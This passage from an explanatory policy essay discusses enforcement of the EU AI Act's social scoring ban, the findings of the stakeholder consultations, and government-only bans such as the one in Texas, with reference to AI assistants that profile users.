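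Time limits are unlikely to protect a company that kept a score for years. The AI Office has five years to act, and for a continuing breach the period starts when the breach ends. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), draft rules from October would let each of six investigative steps restart the period, up to a total of ten years. This matters because enforcement can be slow. The Dutch fine over childcare benefits came eight years after the tax administration introduced its risk model.

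The office can fine companies up to the same maximum as a national authority. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the 7% ceiling is €700 million. The office can also impose daily payments on a company that refuses to provide information or correct a breach. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for the same provider.

A company can also offer commitments, such as deleting a label or separating its safety flags from its advertising system. If the office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case without finding a breach. That could help users sooner than a long dispute over a fine, but it would leave the meaning of the ban unsettled, since no court would have to interpret it. Many of the open questions about assistants need a court judgment, so it may be worth taking the first few cases to a ruling.

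Fines go into the EU budget. The AI Act doesn't entitle the decorator to compensation, so she would have to claim it under the GDPR or national law and show what she had lost.

### What the consultations asked for

Before writing its Guidelines, the Commission asked the public which parts of the bans needed explaining. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), a study by the Brussels research institute CEPS, summarises the 383 replies. On social scoring, 168 respondents wanted clarity about what counts as evaluating or classifying people, 146 about unrelated contexts and 134 about unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Only 46 thought nothing needed clarifying.

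Respondents worried that a broad reading would catch credit scoring, fraud prevention and marketing segmentation, and asked for thresholds and examples. CEPS doesn't match the comments to particular groups, but these are mostly business concerns, and industry bodies, AI providers and deployers made up 47.2% of respondents, while citizens made up 5.74%. The replies are therefore a good guide to what companies find unclear, but not to public opinion. Not all of them were hostile to the ban. 74 respondents said they knew of a system that already met all the ban's conditions, and many of their examples concerned welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands and Denmark.

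Amnesty International, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and NJCM, a Dutch lawyers' human rights organisation, argued in their reply to the Dutch data protection authority that the ban on social scoring should cover automated risk profiling generally, including in banking, housing and employment. They also asked for a high bar for accepting a risk profile as proportionate, and for the burden of proof to fall on the organisation that uses a system rather than on the people it scores.

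The Commission listed credit scoring, fraud checks and targeted advertising as practices that can be lawful, as businesses had hoped, but it attached conditions and set no numerical thresholds. Paragraph 171 comes close to the campaigners' position on the burden of proof, though only for official checks. The Commission didn't adopt their view that the ban should cover risk profiling in general.

Genicot finds the flexible wording useful. The case for it is particularly good for assistants, because the drafters in 2021 could not have listed memory summaries or learned user profiles, yet the final text can cover both. A threshold such as "a number based on at least three sources" would have been out of date within a couple of years, and companies would have designed their products to avoid meeting it.

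This uncertainty hurts honest companies, which can't be sure where they stand, and regulators, who may hesitate to test an unclear rule against a well-funded opponent. Businesses are right that this is unfair when the fines are so high, but fixed thresholds are the wrong remedy. It would be better for the Commission to say exactly which records providers should keep, and to be more lenient with those that kept them but misjudged a borderline case. Companies would then know what to do, although they still couldn't predict the verdict.

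### Bans that bind only governments

Other places have copied the idea of a ban without applying it to companies. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, uses much of the EU's wording. It forbids government bodies to use AI to classify people by social behaviour or personal characteristics to give them a social score, if this may lead to either kind of worse treatment named in the EU's ban or to the infringement of a legal right, which the EU's ban doesn't list. The state attorney general enforces the act, offenders have 60 days to fix a violation, and individuals can't sue.

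The Texas ban also requires an intent to calculate or assign a social score. A city housing office that ranked applicants with an assistant might escape the ban by saying it only wanted summaries. That excuse would not work under the EU's ban if the office in fact used the system to classify people. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 that also rejects AI social scoring, but it is not binding.

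The Dutch cases are the best argument for a narrower ban like the one in Texas, since all of them involved a public authority. Unlike the decorator, who can quickly switch assistants, parents can't choose another tax administration. Such a ban is also easier to enforce, because parliaments, ombudsmen and freedom of information laws already give the public some view of what governments do.

Private scoring does similar harm, however. Amnesty International cites a 2024 ruling by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the bank ING had discriminated against two customers by blocking and checking payments because of a name that didn't sound Dutch. Discrimination law was enough in that case because it forbids treating people worse for that reason, but it usually doesn't cover debt. If a company's assistant gave a Texan worse service because she once mentioned her unpaid rent, she would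 have trouble finding a discrimination law or a social scoring law to rely on.
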